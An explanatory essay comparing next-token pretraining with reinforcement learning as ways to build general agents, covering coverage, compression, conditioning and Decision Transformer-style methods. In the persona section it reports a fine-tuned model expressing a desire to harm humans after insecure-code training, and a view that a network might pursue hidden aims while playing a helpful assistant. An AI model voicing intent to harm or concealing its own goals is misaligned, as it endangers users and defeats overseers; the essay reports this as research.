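# Can Self-Supervised Sequence Pretraining Replace Reinforcement Learning as the Route to General Agents?

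## The two training objectives and the question between them

A general agent is an AI system that can pursue many kinds of goals in many settings. It could, for example, write a program, search the web for a medical answer, play an unfamiliar game and steer a robot arm. Researchers try to train such systems in two main ways. In self-supervised sequence pretraining (pretraining), a model learns to predict the next element of recorded sequences, such as web text, game records or robot logs, without labels or rewards. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model makes its own attempts at a task, receives a score for each, and changes so that higher-scoring attempts become more likely. Developers use both methods to train the leading language models of 2026.

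People disagree about whether general agents need reinforcement learning (RL) or whether self-supervised pretraining on recorded behaviour is enough. The argument for pretraining is that the recordings cover millions of people with different aims and levels of skill. A good predictor has to be able to continue the behaviour of any of them, whereas training for reward favours keeping only the behaviour that scores best. On this view, pretraining supplies the generality and RL reduces it. The opposing argument is that recordings show only what somebody has already done, and that a model that never acts during training can't be corrected based on the results of its own actions. Both arguments depend on what the two kinds of training optimise.

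### Policies, trajectories and training stages

A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in a given situation. A thermostat's policy might be to turn the heating on with probability one when the temperature is below 19 degrees. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. After "the cat sat on the", the model's policy might give "mat" a probability of 40% and "floor" 15%. A text predictor is therefore formally a policy, even if no one uses it to act. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of observations and actions, sometimes with rewards, such as a game of chess or ten minutes of a robot arm's camera images and motor commands.

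Chess can also serve as a small model of the whole training process. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote each move as four tokens (the piece, its starting square, its destination, and a flag for events such as check) and pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a sequence in whatever way its training data makes likely. A base model for text, given the question "What is the capital of Peru?", may well continue with another quiz question, because many web pages contain lists of them.

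Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training by prediction on a smaller set of chosen examples. For a chatbot these might be a few thousand good answers to users' questions; for the chess models they were puzzles with candidate lines of play written out before the solution. Shen and colleagues then applied RL, with a reward of 1 if every move of the model's solution matched the known one and 0 otherwise. This is RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the result. Many qualities, such as how well a summary reads, can't be checked this way, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) people compare pairs of answers, a second model is trained to predict their preferences, and that model's scores become the reward. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) also distinguishes RLVR from RLHF by the source of the reward.

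Entropy, cross-entropy loss and KL divergence describe how spread out a policy is and how well it predicts. Entropy measures the spread of a distribution. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. Cross-entropy loss is the average negative log-probability that a model gives to what came next, so lower is better. A model that gives heads a 90% probability has a loss of about 1.74 bits per toss on a fair coin, because half the tosses come up tails, to which it gave only 10%. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it is 0.74 bits, the amount by which the loss exceeds the coin's entropy. The order of the two distributions matters, and measuring from the model to the coin instead gives 0.53 bits.

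### The two formulas, worked through

Write x for a situation, y for what follows it, and π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to y in situation x. E stands for an average. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, set out the two objectives in essentially this form:

Prediction: minimise L(π) = −E[log π(y | x)], where x and y both come from the recorded data.

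Reward: maximise J(π) = E[r(x, y)], where x comes from a set of tasks, y comes from π itself, and r is the reward.

The first formula covers both pretraining and SFT, which use different data. The second uses examples the model generates itself instead of recorded ones, and the reward determines how much each example counts.

Suppose someone has recorded walkers at a fork in a path. Half go left, 30% go right, and 20% stay. A reward function gives 1 for going left, 0.9 for going right, and 0 for staying. Four policies score as follows.

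| Policy (left / right / stay) | Cross-entropy on the records, in bits | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 1.49 | 0.77 |
| 33 / 33 / 33 | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| 90 / 5 / 5 | 2.24 | 0.95 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | infinite | 1.00 |

No policy predicts the walkers better than 50/30/20, because cross-entropy always equals the entropy of the records plus the KL divergence from the records to the model. Training cannot change the entropy, and the divergence is zero only when the model matches the records exactly. The policy that always goes left has infinite loss because it gives zero probability to what half the walkers did.

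For reward the ranking is different. Expected reward is a weighted average of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the way to raise a weighted average is to move all the weight onto the largest number. Going right is nearly as good as going left, and the best policy still never does it. It would make no difference to that end point if going right earned 0.999. (RLHF usually adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which stops training short of this extreme.)

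Song and colleagues also show that the two formulas are more closely related than they look. A basic RL update can be read as a prediction step whose target is the model's own output, reweighted by reward. In the walkers example, we can let the model refit itself completely to that target in each round, although this exaggerates the speed of real training. After one round, the probability of staying is zero and the split is 65% left to 35% right, so going right has become more likely than it was at the start. Each later round cuts the odds of right against left by a tenth, so the probability of going right falls to about 17% after ten rounds and 0.3% after fifty. A small preference compounds in this way because the RL target changes with the model, whereas ordinary pretraining fits a fixed target.

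However, the predictor in this example is broad because the walkers went different ways, not because of the logarithm. If the data included only walkers who went left, the best predictor would always go left too. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) makes the same point about SFT with a single target answer per prompt, where the ideal solution gives that answer probability one. Reward also doesn't always favour a single action. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who adapts, a player who always chooses rock soon loses, so training for reward has to produce a mixture of actions. The claim that prediction is broad and reward is narrow is therefore partly about the data and rewards that people typically use.

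### Coverage, steerability and trainability

"Broad" has at least three meanings in this debate, and much of the apparent disagreement comes from sliding between them.

Coverage is the set of behaviours to which a model gives more than negligible probability. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures it as the share of recorded behaviour that the model makes at least N times less likely than the records do, for a chosen number N. A low share means good coverage. For the 90/5/5 policy, going right is six times too rare and staying is four times too rare, so at N = 5 the uncovered share is 30%. For the policy that always goes left, it is 50% at any N. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage in this sense is necessary and sufficient for success when drawing N answers from a model and keeping the best, a common way of using models. The usual training loss tracks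 coverage only loosely, because the loss is an average while coverage concerns the tail. In one graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence kept falling through training while coverage at some points got worse.

Steerability is the range of behaviours that a prompt or other condition can call up. A walker who always goes left unless asked to go right has a narrow habit but is still steerable. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with meat by default but should switch when it learns that the user is vegan. They treat a narrow default and a failure to switch as separate properties, neither of which implies the other, and one of their experiments supports this. They trained models toward one side of a value disagreement until, on many multiple-choice questions, the models picked that side's answer even when told to answer from the other side. Further training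 only on recognising which answer fits which view then restored much of the lost steerability but left the default mostly unchanged.

General ability can also hold steady while steerability drops. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on tasks where the model must pick up an unfamiliar pattern, such as one person's opinions, from examples in the prompt. The instruction-tuned versions were significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. On standard capability tests with examples in the prompt, they were more accurate in 8 of 24 comparisons and less accurate in 2.

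The third meaning, trainability, is the range of behaviours that modest further training can reach. Most papers call it plasticity. Testing a model's current answers does not measure it directly. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay, a pretraining setting that pulls a network's weights toward zero. In some runs, stronger weight decay produced a model that predicted text worse but did better after fine-tuning.

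Trainability is also where the simple contrast between the two objectives fails most plainly, because training a model to predict can reduce it. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on worked mathematics for either 2 or 32 passes through the data. The longer run raised its score on a standard test only from 15.2% to 15.8%, while the entropy of its token choices fell from 0.184 to 0.024, and RL afterwards improved it much less. Repeating a small dataset 32 times is an extreme case of SFT and a poor stand-in for pretraining on fresh web text. But *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports some loss of trainability even after long, ordinary pretraining on an unchanging mixture of text, though the loss came later in larger models.

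RL can increase trainability while it narrows behaviour. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) trained pairs of identical copies of a small language model on a game with two moves. One copy earned rewards for its own answers, while its twin received the same rewards in the same order whatever it answered, a design taken from experiments on learned helplessness in dogs. The copies that controlled their rewards gave the rewarded pair of moves in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, against 634 for their twins, so their coverage of the alternatives was much narrower. They then learned a new game faster than their twins in all eight pairs, including versions of it where they started behind. Copies that had no reward training learned at about the twins' pace, which suggests that control helped and not merely that its absence hurt. These are very small models on a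 toy task, and nobody knows yet how far the effect extends, but the result shows that a claim that RL narrows models needs to specify what is narrowed, such as their range of behaviour or their capacity to learn.

### From game-playing systems to the pipeline of 2026

In the 2010s, the most striking general learning methods came from RL on games. DeepMind's AlphaGo (2016) began by imitating human Go games and then improved through RL. Its successor, AlphaZero (2017), learned from self-play alone. Language models instead learned by predicting the next token. From GPT-2 to GPT-3 in 2020 and beyond, researchers kept that objective and mostly added data and scale, as Vedder recounts in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*. RL returned as a final training step in 2022, when OpenAI used RLHF to make its InstructGPT models follow instructions. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026)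 describes ChatGPT as that method packaged for general users.

Since 2024, RL has been more than a finishing step. Developers began using it to train "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, on problems that a program can check. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on an index of many benchmarks began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. The timing suggests that RL may have contributed to the speedup, but other things also changed in those years.

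The K2 Team (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, documents a current pipeline in unusual detail. The team first trained its largest model, with 375 billion parameters, to predict 15.1 trillion tokens of text and code. Midtraining continued the same objective on another 1.9 trillion selected tokens, including trajectories of agents at work. The team then used RL to train five specialists, in search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, merged their weights into one model, and closed the remaining gaps with SFT. Pretraining used most of the compute, but Vedder writes that most training compute in the field now goes into RL, so the balance evidently differs between developers.

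Midtraining also makes the two routes harder to separate. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) used midtraining data that was 10% agent trajectories, some of them generated by earlier teacher models. If RL shaped those teachers, a student trained only on prediction still learns behavior that RL produced. "Pretraining without RL" can therefore mean either that one model skipped the RL stage or that no RL took place anywhere in the history of its data. The second condition is much stronger and is harder to meet in 2026.

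### Whether agents need RL, and what each method puts out of reach

The first of the two questions in this debate is whether a general agent needs RL at all. Shen and colleagues describe one camp that would put additional compute into the pretrained model and another that would put it into experience. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic also give different weight to pretraining and RL. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's Pachocki (2026) writes that the methods of modern AI are mostly ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from training a predictor. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's Kaplan (2026) stresses that the pretraining loss does not reflect RL, the stage at which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

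For language, RL almost certainly needs pretraining. As Shen and colleagues point out, RL from a random start is not yet practical there, because there are too many choices and rewards are too rare. The larger K2-Horizon models choose among 250,624 tokens at every step. A model choosing at random would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10^54 attempts, and until it succeeded it would have nothing to learn from. This is why RL on language models starts from a pretrained model. Whether pretraining also needs RL is an open question, and the answer may be different in principle, with unlimited recordings, than on a realistic budget.

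Each kind of training also makes some behaviours hard to reach. Suppose the walkers had a fourth option, a jump over the fence worth a reward of 5, which nobody in the records ever took. A predictor learns to give the jump almost no probability, and its objective will never raise that probability because it doesn't include rewards. RL would strongly reinforce the jump after the first success, but the model has to try it first, and at a probability of one in a million that takes about a million attempts on average. Staying put is common in the records, so the predictor keeps it as an option, but the reward maximiser drops it for good, even though a later user might want a walker that can wait.

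The answer to one question can favor RL while the answer to the other counts against it. RL may be the only practical way to find the jump, and the same training may remove the ability to wait. Evidence that RL narrows a model therefore does not show that agents can do without it, and a model that scores higher after RL may still have lost abilities it had before.

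## How prediction stores many behaviours in one model

The case for pretraining depends on one network being able to store the habits of very many people at once. Information theory gives the clearest account of why prediction pushes a network to do this, starting from the link between predicting data and compressing it.

### Prediction as compression

Suppose a sender wants to report what the walkers at the fork did, using as few bits as possible. Common events should get short codes and rare events long ones, and the ideal length for an event with probability p is −log₂ p bits. Under the 50/30/20 policy, left takes 1 bit, right takes 1.74 and staying takes 2.32, for an average of 1.49 bits, which is the policy's cross-entropy. A sender using the 90/5/5 policy would need only 0.15 bits for each walker who went left but 4.32 for each of the others, which is why that policy's cross-entropy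 is higher. A predictor's loss is therefore the average length of a code based on its predictions. The log-perplexity that OpenAI recorded measures the same quantity.

A sender can't transmit 0.15 bits separately, so arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, turns the whole sequence into a single number between 0 and 1. Left gets the first 50% of that range, right the next 30% and staying the last 20%. If the first walker goes left, the sender keeps the range from 0 to 0.5 and divides it in the same proportions. A second walker who goes right narrows it to 0.25–0.40, and a third who goes left narrows it to 0.25–0.325. The binary digits 0100 identify an interval inside that range, so the message takes four bits, compared with an ideal length of 3.74. A receiver with the same predictor repeats the divisions to recover what the three walkers did.

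Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, put the overhead of this method at no more than 2 bits per sequence, regardless of length. In practice, the encoder and decoder must also compute identical probabilities, which neural networks often fail to do. Hu and Tang (2026), in *A Model-Driven Lossless Compression Algorithm Resistant to Mismatch*, note that even small differences can make decoding fail.

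The theory linking prediction to compression goes back to Claude Shannon's work in 1948. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tested it by using Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained on text, to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. Wikipedia shrank to 8.3% of its size, against 32.3% with the standard program gzip. The images shrank to 48.0% and the speech to 21.0%, beating the specialised formats PNG (58.5%) and FLAC (30.3%). The paper's abstract gives lower Chinchilla figures for images and speech, 43.4% and 16.4%. A 3.2-million-parameter model trained only on Wikipedia more than doubled the size of the images. The two models differ in size as well as training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of broader data.

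These percentages leave out the size of the compressor itself. Chinchilla's weights take up about 140 gigabytes, so counting them would make a compressed gigabyte about 140 times larger than the original. A model that large saves space overall only when it compresses terabytes of data.

Later work has used compression to evaluate language models. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) found, according to Mazor and colleagues' summary, that models that compress better also score higher on tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. *Information Capacity* (2025) rates models by how well they compress text relative to the computation they use.

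Turning a compressor into a predictor is harder than turning a predictor into a compressor. One method is to measure how many bits each possible next byte would add to a gzip file, and treat the byte that adds the fewest as the most likely. When Delétang and colleagues continued images this way, the results were much noisier than Chinchilla's. Mazor and colleagues explain why such attempts give poor results. If a compressor keeps files in alphabetical order, all texts that begin "the cat sat on the" have neighbouring codes. The size of that block gives the probability of the phrase, and a search can find it quickly. If the compressor scrambles the order, the probability can't be read off this way. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, on which much of cryptography relies), some data has a perfect compressor but no practical predictor that comes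 close to matching it. The case for pretraining needs only the conversion from predictor to compressor, which doesn't have this limitation.

### Inferring who is acting

A predictor can achieve shorter codes by working out whose behaviour it is continuing. Suppose two chess players each supplied half of the recorded games. Player A opens with the king's pawn 90% of the time and player B 20%. After that opening, the probability that A is playing is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 82%. Suppose also that A castles early in 70% of games and B in 10%, whatever the opening. The best prediction for early castling is the average of these two rates, weighted by the probability of each player, which is 0.82 × 70% + 0.18 × 10%, or 59%. After any other opening, the probability that A is playing falls to 11% and the prediction for early castling to 17%.

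A predictor that ignored the opening would assign early castling a 40% probability in every game, and would need an average of 0.97 bits per game to encode whether the player castled early. Inferring the player from the opening reduces this to 0.83 bits. The games don't include players' names and the training objective doesn't mention players, so the model learns to tell players apart only because doing so saves 0.14 bits per game.

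Keeping both players in one model also adds very little to the prediction loss. A mixture that starts with equal weights gives any game at least half the probability that the right player's own model would give it. Halving a probability adds 1 bit of loss, so over a game of any length the mixture's loss is at most 1 bit higher than that of a predictor that knew the player from the start. With a million equally common authors, the difference is at most 20 bits per document. Delétang and colleagues give the general form of this bound for a mixture of every computable predictor, where the extra loss relative to any one predictor is at most the length of its program. A model that contained only player B would incur extra loss in game after game by A.

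The bound applies to an ideal mixture that contains an accurate model of every author. A real network has limited capacity, and its errors on an author who wrote one document in a million add almost nothing to the average loss, so training does little to correct them. Chen and colleagues measured this gap between average loss and rare behaviour as coverage.

Evidence about the author also accumulates quickly. Five independent clues as strong as the king's pawn opening would make the odds 1,845 to 1 in favour of A, and the model would then play almost exactly as A does. A short prompt can therefore select one behaviour from a very large store. Eric Jang's essay *Just Ask for Generalization* proposes a way to train agents that relies on this effect.

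*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) collects evidence that real language models organise what they know by author. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, and it began to express a desire to harm humans in unrelated conversations. The effect disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. In another, a model trained to use archaic bird names also stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. Both results make sense if training changes the model's estimate of what sort of author would write such text. Someone who adds security holes to code without being asked is probably malicious, and malicious people are also more likely to say they want to harm others.

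Researchers found further support in GPT-4o, where a feature that strongly controls this spread of bad behaviour also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. All of these experiments used fine-tuned models, so their evidence about pretraining is indirect. Marks and colleagues add that features inherited from pretraining may simply be the easiest for current methods to find.

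### The predictor and the characters it imitates

*Simulators* (2022), an essay written in the GPT-3 era by the pseudonymous writer janus, argues that people were confusing the predictor with the characters in its output. janus calls the model a simulator and the people, chatbots and other processes it produces simulacra. The essay compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern both a student who passes an exam and one who fails it. The failure is evidence about the student rather than the laws. Likewise, a language model's wrong answer may only show that the prompt led it to simulate someone who would get the question wrong. The essay quotes a user who got a correct answer by telling the model to simulate a "supersmart" version of itself.

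This leads janus to the prediction orthogonality thesis, which holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill, up to the limit of the model's own power. The thesis assumes that intelligence and goals can vary independently and that a good enough model can in principle predict an agent. Lowering the loss therefore doesn't push a model toward any particular goal, or even toward competence. For example, a model that predicts beginners' chess moves has to reproduce their blunders and would score worse if it played better. RL, by contrast, pushes the policy itself toward whatever earns reward, so the policy and the agent are usually the same thing.

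The essay also points out that pretraining doesn't reward a model for steering a text toward passages that are easier to predict, because the model's output never becomes its next input. One might fear such steering from an agent whose goal was to predict well.

An obvious objection is that a model can predict an agent without being one, just as I can be sure that a locksmith will open a door without being able to open it myself.

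A language model comes closer than that, because it predicts the moves themselves, and a model that gives a grandmaster's next move a high probability can also play it. But an agent that makes a mistake tries to recover from it, whereas a mistake changes a predictor's estimate of who is playing. If a model imitating player A happens to sample an opening that A doesn't usually play, it assigns a lower probability to A being the player, and may continue the game as player B.

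A predictor is also trained to output what is likely, which isn't always what would work. Given the words "the cure for Alzheimer's disease is", a base model continues as a human author would, and no human author knows the cure. *Simulators* accepts this point and describes GPT as optimised for realism over correctness.

janus disputes another objection, that the training data limits what a model can imitate. Language is made of parts that combine freely, janus argues, so a model that learns how they combine can continue situations nobody has written about. On this view, a model can learn the regularities behind all the records in a dataset, and these may support better behaviour than the best single record. Similarly, people worked out the laws of physics from a limited number of observations and apply them to cases they have never seen.

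But the essay lists a weak point in this answer among its open questions. If the records cover only some conditions, many different rules can fit them equally well and still give different predictions for the rest. For example, if the recorded walkers never jump the fence, the records fit whether jumping would help them or break a leg. Predicting those records better can't show which is true, although other data, such as a book about fences, might.

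It is also uncertain whether the simulator picture still holds after RL. Marks and colleagues set out a range of views. At one end, the network is like an operating system with no aims of its own, and only the character it runs pursues goals. At the other, the network has alien aims and plays the helpful assistant only as a means to them. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model prefers and one it dislikes. When heads meant the preferred task, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of the test, the base model usually gave the two sides about equal probability. The assistant's preferences had therefore affected text that was supposed to be the user's, which would not happen with a pure predictor.

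Outside the chat format, fine-tuned models mostly continue text as base models do. Given a request for a poem about cats, Claude Opus 4.6 treated it as part of a programming notebook and filled in the file's metadata. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle whether all of a model's goals come from characters. They expect more post-training to make goals that come from no character more likely, because RL can produce skill without human examples, as it did in AlphaZero. *Simulators* is best supported as an account of base models, which developers now rarely deploy without further training.

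### How much one example can teach

Another argument for pretraining concerns how much information each kind of training supplies. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, learning whether one attempt succeeded gives −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average. This peaks at 1 bit when the success rate is 50% and falls to 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. It also falls as success nears certainty. Text provides a training signal at every token, and the signal is larger for tokens to which the model assigned lower probability.

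In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates how much information each method provides per token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, and each new token still provides about 3 bits once a model has learned to use most of the information in the context. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a single pass or fail, which provides at most one bit, or less than 0.0001 bits per token. For agent tasks that take a million tokens, the maximum is a hundred times lower.

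These are upper limits on what training offers, and a model may learn much less. For example, a predictor of fair coin tosses has a loss of 1 bit per toss even when it has nothing left to learn. Ord checks the pretraining figure against GPT-4, estimating a trillion parameters and ten trillion training tokens, and finds room for about 3 bits per token. That assumes each parameter stores about 30 bits. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines, cites work that measured about 2 bits per parameter, which would leave room for only 0.2 bits per token. That is still 2,000 times the RL limit per token for attempts of 10,000 tokens.

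Thinking Machines also give a mathematical reason for the limit. In policy gradient methods, the standard kind of RL for language models, each update is a direction multiplied by a score. The direction depends only on the model and its latest attempt, so all information about what the task rewards must come from the score. If the score can take only a few values, it provides at most a few bits of information, however large the model. If every attempt fails, it provides none. Schulman and colleagues caution that the limit may not apply to other kinds of RL, such as methods that also train the agent to predict what it will observe.

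If RL supplies so little information, a small change to a model should be enough to store it. Thinking Machines tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on. One of their RL runs used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which supplied at most one bit per attempt, or 320,000 bits in total. Training the smallest add-on, with 3 million parameters, worked as well as training the whole model. In supervised fine-tuning, small add-ons fell behind full training once the data exceeded their capacity.

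In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 parameters, 26 bytes in all, in a model with 7 billion. RL raised the model's score on grade-school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning of the same number of parameters raised it to 83%. With 120 parameters, RL reached 95% and supervised fine-tuning reached 84%. Some of the gain may come from learning the expected answer format, because the paper lists the untrained model at 88% under another set-up. On six mathematics tests, most of them harder, training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from training every parameter.

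Their explanation is that a reward helps identify which bits matter. Over repeated attempts, features that lead to success correlate with reward, and the effects of the rest cancel out. A worked solution doesn't separate the method from the wording, so a model that learns from it has to learn both. Much of the information in text does seem to concern wording. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) describes a question-and-answer protocol that can encode some language-model answers in fewer than 10 bits, preserving most of their meaning but not their exact words. Ord also concedes that whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment rarely matters.

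So the number of bits doesn't show which kind of training is more useful. It does suggest that the two kinds do different jobs, since 26 bytes can't hold a mathematics course and must mostly draw on abilities the model already had. Ord also guesses that RL deepens the skills it trains but adds little breadth. This is plausible for facts and unrelated skills, which need room of their own, but less convincing for general habits. A small change to the model's estimate of who is writing can alter its behaviour on every topic, as happened in the insecure-code experiments.

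## Getting an agent out of a sequence predictor by conditioning

If a short prompt can select one author from millions, a prompt might also select an expert's policy from recordings of people and programs at every level of skill. In *Just Ask for Generalization* (2021), the robotics researcher Eric Jang proposes training a model by supervised learning on many policies, good and bad, each with a description of what it achieved. At test time, the user describes the behaviour they want to the model. Giving a predictor an input that selects which behaviour it continues is called conditioning. If this works well enough, it removes the need to train the agent to maximise reward.

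### Jang's case against direct optimisation

Jang starts from the view that diverse data matters more to generalisation than clever model design, so the best training method is the one that absorbs diverse data fastest. Supervised learning can take in recordings from any source in very large batches, while RL has to measure how well the agent's own attempts went. This is hard to do for a robot with millions of tasks, because measuring the success rate on just one task to within a couple of percentage points takes thousands of trials.

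Suppose an oracle could name the best action in every situation. Imitating it would change the model in a certain direction. Jang roughly estimates that finding the same direction equally reliably from rewards takes on the order of H(s₀) × H(a) times as many attempts. H(s₀) is the entropy of the starting situations, which include the choice of task, and H(a) is the entropy of the model's actions. With a million equally likely tasks and eight equally likely actions, the entropies are about 20 bits and 3 bits, so RL would need about 60 times as many attempts. The first factor reflects the attempts needed to find out how well the policy does on average, and the second those needed to find out which actions were responsible.

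Jang calls the estimate "hand-wavy", and it can't be taken literally. Measuring entropy with natural logarithms instead of base-2 logarithms changes the factor from 60 to about 29. With only one starting situation, the formula gives zero, although RL still needs attempts.

A more serious problem is that the estimate compares RL with imitating an oracle, which is not available in practice. The real alternative to RL is to imitate imperfect recordings and hope that the model generalises from a description of excellent behaviour to the behaviour itself. The estimate doesn't cover how often that works. By Jang's formula, RL should also be much more efficient after pretraining, because pretraining lowers the entropy of the model's actions.

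Jang's evidence for conditioning comes partly from AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program. AlphaStar did better when it was trained to imitate all human players, with labels for their skill, than when it was trained to imitate only expert-level strategies. The label can also be a sentence. If a person watches a robot's aimless movements and writes down what it happened to do, the description can serve as an instruction and the recording as a demonstration of how to follow it. Jang would approach alignment the same way, by labeling a model's outputs with the objective they turned out to satisfy, training on all of them, and then conditioning on the objective people want.

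### Labelling recordings with the reward still to come

The most studied version of the idea uses the score as the description. Suppose a recorded game lasts four steps and earns rewards of 0, 3, 0 and 2. Each step's label is its return-to-go, the total reward from that step to the end, so the labels are 5, 5, 2 and 2. The training sequence lists the return-to-go, state and action for each step in order, and the model learns to predict each action from everything before it.

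At test time, the user sets the first label to a high value, say 5, and the model chooses an action. The user subtracts any reward the agent earns from the label. Once the agent has earned 3, the label is 2, and the model chooses actions like those of a player who will earn 2 more.

Barto and Dietterich wrote in 2004 that "in general, there is no way" to turn an RL problem into a supervised one. A reward shows how good an action was but not which action would have been best. *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) avoided this difficulty by treating every trajectory as a correct demonstration of how to get the return it got. The trained agent follows commands that specify a return and a number of steps in which to earn it.

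The agent begins with random play. It then alternates between supervised learning on its best trajectories so far and new attempts in which it is commanded to achieve a high return. The requested return is between the average of the best recent episodes and one standard deviation above it. Because the agent keeps only its best trajectories, it may stop following commands for low returns. Selecting data by score can therefore narrow behaviour even when the agent is trained only to predict.

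*Reward-Conditioned Policies*, by Kumar, Peng and Levine, proposed a similar method in the same year. *RvS*, by Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), reports that the method got good results only by also giving extra weight to actions that turned out better than expected.

In *Decision Transformer* (2021), Chen, Lu and colleagues dropped the new attempts and the extra weights. They trained a GPT-style network on fixed recordings and compared it with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a leading method for RL from recordings alone (offline RL). CQL estimates the value of each action as its reward plus the estimated value of the situation it leads to, an approach called dynamic programming. On four Atari games with 500,000 recorded steps each, Decision Transformer scored higher than CQL on Breakout and Seaquest, slightly lower on Pong, and far lower on Qbert (15 against 104, where 100 is a professional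 player's score).

Decision Transformer's clearest advantage came when the reward arrived long after the action that earned it. In one game, the agent has to pick up a key in the first room to open a door in the third. After training on 1,000 random trajectories, Decision Transformer succeeded in 71.8% of attempts and CQL in 13.1%. In another test, Chen, Lu and colleagues withheld all reward until the end of the episode. On one dataset from a simulated hopping robot, CQL's score fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while Decision Transformer's barely changed.

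On nine datasets from simulated walking and hopping robots, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 and CQL averaged 63.9. The CQL figure came from older versions of the datasets, which contained errors. When Emmons and colleagues ran CQL on all nine corrected datasets, it averaged 80.6, ahead of Decision Transformer.

Imitating only the 10% of the data with the highest returns is a much simpler method, and it also did about as well as Decision Transformer on many of the robot datasets. But on Breakout, where data was scarce, it scored 28.5 against Decision Transformer's 267.5. This suggests that return labels help most when there are too few good trajectories to learn from those alone.

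### Gato and Algorithm Distillation

A score doesn't identify which of several hundred tasks a model should perform. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) used demonstrations instead. Its model, DeepMind's Gato, had 1.2 billion parameters and learned by prediction to perform 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images, holding conversations and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. A quarter of its training sequences began with part of another episode of the same task. At test time, a successful demonstration in the prompt selects the task. Gato reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 tasks.

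The experts were specialist agents, each trained by RL on one task or group of tasks. Reed and colleagues recorded them and kept mainly the episodes with at least 80% of the expert's return. Gato therefore shows that prediction can combine hundreds of policies in one network, but RL had produced most of the skill. Combining tasks also reduced performance at this size. Gato matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games, while a model of the same size trained only on Atari did so on 44.

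New tasks were harder for Gato. Its context held only 1,024 tokens, too few for an informative demonstration of an unfamiliar task, so Reed and colleagues fine-tuned it instead. All its robot data showed a red block being stacked on a blue one. After fine-tuning on 500 human demonstrations of stacking blue on green, it succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch on the same demonstrations. Pretraining didn't help on a held-out boxing game, perhaps because the game looked so different from the rest of the data.

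Neither Gato nor Decision Transformer gets better with practice unless someone changes its weights. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, suspected that this was because the models' training data never showed learning within a single context. They recorded RL agents throughout training and trained a transformer to predict the next action from a history covering several episodes. To predict the actions of an improving agent, the model has to infer what the agent would have learned from its earlier attempts.

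One test used a dark 9 × 9 grid in which the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. The training data covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 combinations of key and door positions. With its weights frozen, the model explored, remembered where it had found rewards, and reached near-optimal play on mostly unseen combinations. A model trained only on expert trajectories failed to explore in most of the environments. The model needed a context covering two to four episodes to learn near-optimally.

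The model also needed less experience than the RL agents it imitated, partly because those agents had divided their experience among many parallel copies, while the model learned from a single copy's history. Training on every tenth episode of a history also sped up learning, presumably because it taught the model to make larger improvements at each step. The original agents still reached slightly higher final scores.

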